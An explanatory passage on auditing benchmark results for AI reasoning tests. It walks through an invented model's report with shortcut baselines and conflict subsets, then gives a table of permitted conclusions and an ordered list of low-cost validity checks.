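A draft set of voluntary practices from NIST covers analysis and reporting. NIST announced the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. In a separate NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that also estimate how difficult each question is. Such estimates could help an auditor check whether the conflict subset is harder than the rest of a test.

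### A report for one invented model

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends that evaluators state their intended claim, the version of the data, the scoring method, and the conditions under which the result applies. A report on a synthetic reasoning test also needs the shortcut baseline and the scores that distinguish the shortcut from the skill. The example report below is for an invented model on problems like the one about Max, and its margins are 95% intervals.

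| Entry | Result | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill claimed | Following a chain of three to five rules of the form "every X is a Y" | |
| Version and scoring | Version 2, with 1,000 two-choice problems and one answer to each; no unreadable answers | |
| Chance level | 50% | |
| Best shortcut baseline | 80%, from picking the more frequent candidate; a random forest on 12 surface features also reached 80% | ±2.5 |
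| Full score | 94% | ±1.5 |
| Conflict subset | 91% of 200 problems | ±4.0 |
| Second sampler, same chain lengths | 92% of 500 problems; shortcut baseline 50% | ±2.4 |
| Chains of six to ten steps | 78% of 300 problems; shortcut baseline 50% | ±4.7 |
| Possible exposure | Generator public for eight months; training data undisclosed; the model completed none of 200 published problems from their first 60% | |

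The margins assume independent problems. If many problems share a template, the evaluator should use clustered intervals instead.

Counting alone cannot explain the model's score. A model that only counted would get every problem in the conflict subset wrong, and this one got 182 of 200 (91%) right. It scored about 95% on the other 800 problems, roughly 4 points higher. The interval for that difference runs from just below zero to 8 points, so the model may still rely on the count a little.

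The score on longer chains limits the claim. The model scored 94% on chains averaging four steps and 78% on chains averaging eight, but a constant error rate per step would predict about 89% on the longer chains. The length of the text might explain the gap, though the report gives no evidence of the cause.

The completion test makes it unlikely that the model memorised many of the problems, but the model could still have trained on other output from the generator. The second sampler shows that what the model learned doesn't depend on the original mix of problems. If both samplers use the same templates, though, the model may still depend on familiar wording.

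The evaluator can therefore write that the model follows chains of three to five such rules with about 94% accuracy, and that word counts don't explain the score. A claim about deductive reasoning in general would need other tests. For this kind of claim, according to Kearns, scores on several tests of the same skill should agree, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that skill from others.

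### From results to conclusions

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results allows, assuming that the answer key is sound.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The full score is no higher than the best shortcut baseline, and nobody has examined the conflict subset | The test cannot tell whether the model has the skill |
| A shortcut solves almost every problem, leaving only a few in the conflict subset | The test cannot tell, and needs more conflict problems |
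| Scores are equally high on the conflict subset, on the other problems and on a second sampler | The model has the skill for problems of this type and size, unless an untested clue runs through all of them |
| The full score is high, but the model usually picks the shortcut's wrong answer on the conflict subset | The model relies on the shortcut in this test, but may be able to do without it |
| The model follows the shortcut on the original test but scores well after the evaluator removes it | The model has the skill and uses the shortcut when it is available |
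| The full score is high, and the conflict score is near chance | The test cannot tell until the evaluator compares the conflict problems with others of equal difficulty |
| The model does well on one sampler and badly on equally easy problems from another | The model depends on something specific to the first sampler |
| The model scores near chance even on one-step problems | The test cannot tell until someone has checked the prompt, the answer format and the scoring |

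A model can score low on a test and still show evidence of an ability. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models, with rules that went against familiar patterns of wording, and gave no example outputs. Performance varied widely, but some models produced translations that matched the answer key exactly. The researchers present this as proof that the models can sometimes form an abstraction from the meaning of an instruction, not that they understand language as people do. The argument depends on answers that a model would be very unlikely to produce by luck, so a few right answers on a two-choice test would not support it.

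A test that can't show whether a model has a skill may still have other uses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that validity is not a single yes-or-no property, and that a benchmark unsuitable for supporting a broad label may still respond to a meaningful change. For example, a developer could use a leaky test to notice that a new version of a model has stopped following the answer format.

### Which checks to run first

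A full audit takes more time than most benchmark authors have. For Humanity's First Exam, four people attempted each of 315 original questions. At the median time of 1.5 minutes, those 1,260 attempts would take more than 30 hours, not counting grading or checking the variants. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they ask authors to explain the ones they skip. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) includes such an explanation, based on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

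The objection is a good reason not to demand human baselines, second samplers and several interventions from everyone. It has less force against the cheapest checks, which on a generated test need no new answers from the model under evaluation. A sensible order is:

1. List the generator's random choices and look for any that could predict the answer.
2. Score the most common answer for each question type, an empty reply, and a few rules that use one feature each.
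3. Solve every instance with an independent program, and have someone read a random sample of the finished problems.
4. Train a small classifier on surface features, and a stronger model on problems with a necessary part missing.
5. Divide the answers already collected according to whether the best shortcut gives the right answer.

The last step requires the model's answer to each problem, which many benchmark authors don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should. Publishing the answers also lets other researchers test for shortcuts that the benchmark's authors didn't think of.

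The evaluator's next expense should depend on the results. If a shortcut achieves most of the model's score, the evaluator should generate more conflict problems before paying for anything else. If every baseline scores close to chance, a second sampler is more useful because it may reveal a clue that the baselines missed.

The amount of checking should also depend on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends that evaluators state their claim and concentrate on the kinds of validity that matter most to it. An author who reports only that one model beat another on a particular set of problems needs a sound answer key and an interval for the difference. Someone who cites the same scores as evidence that models can, or cannot, reason should also use the conflict problems and the second sampler.
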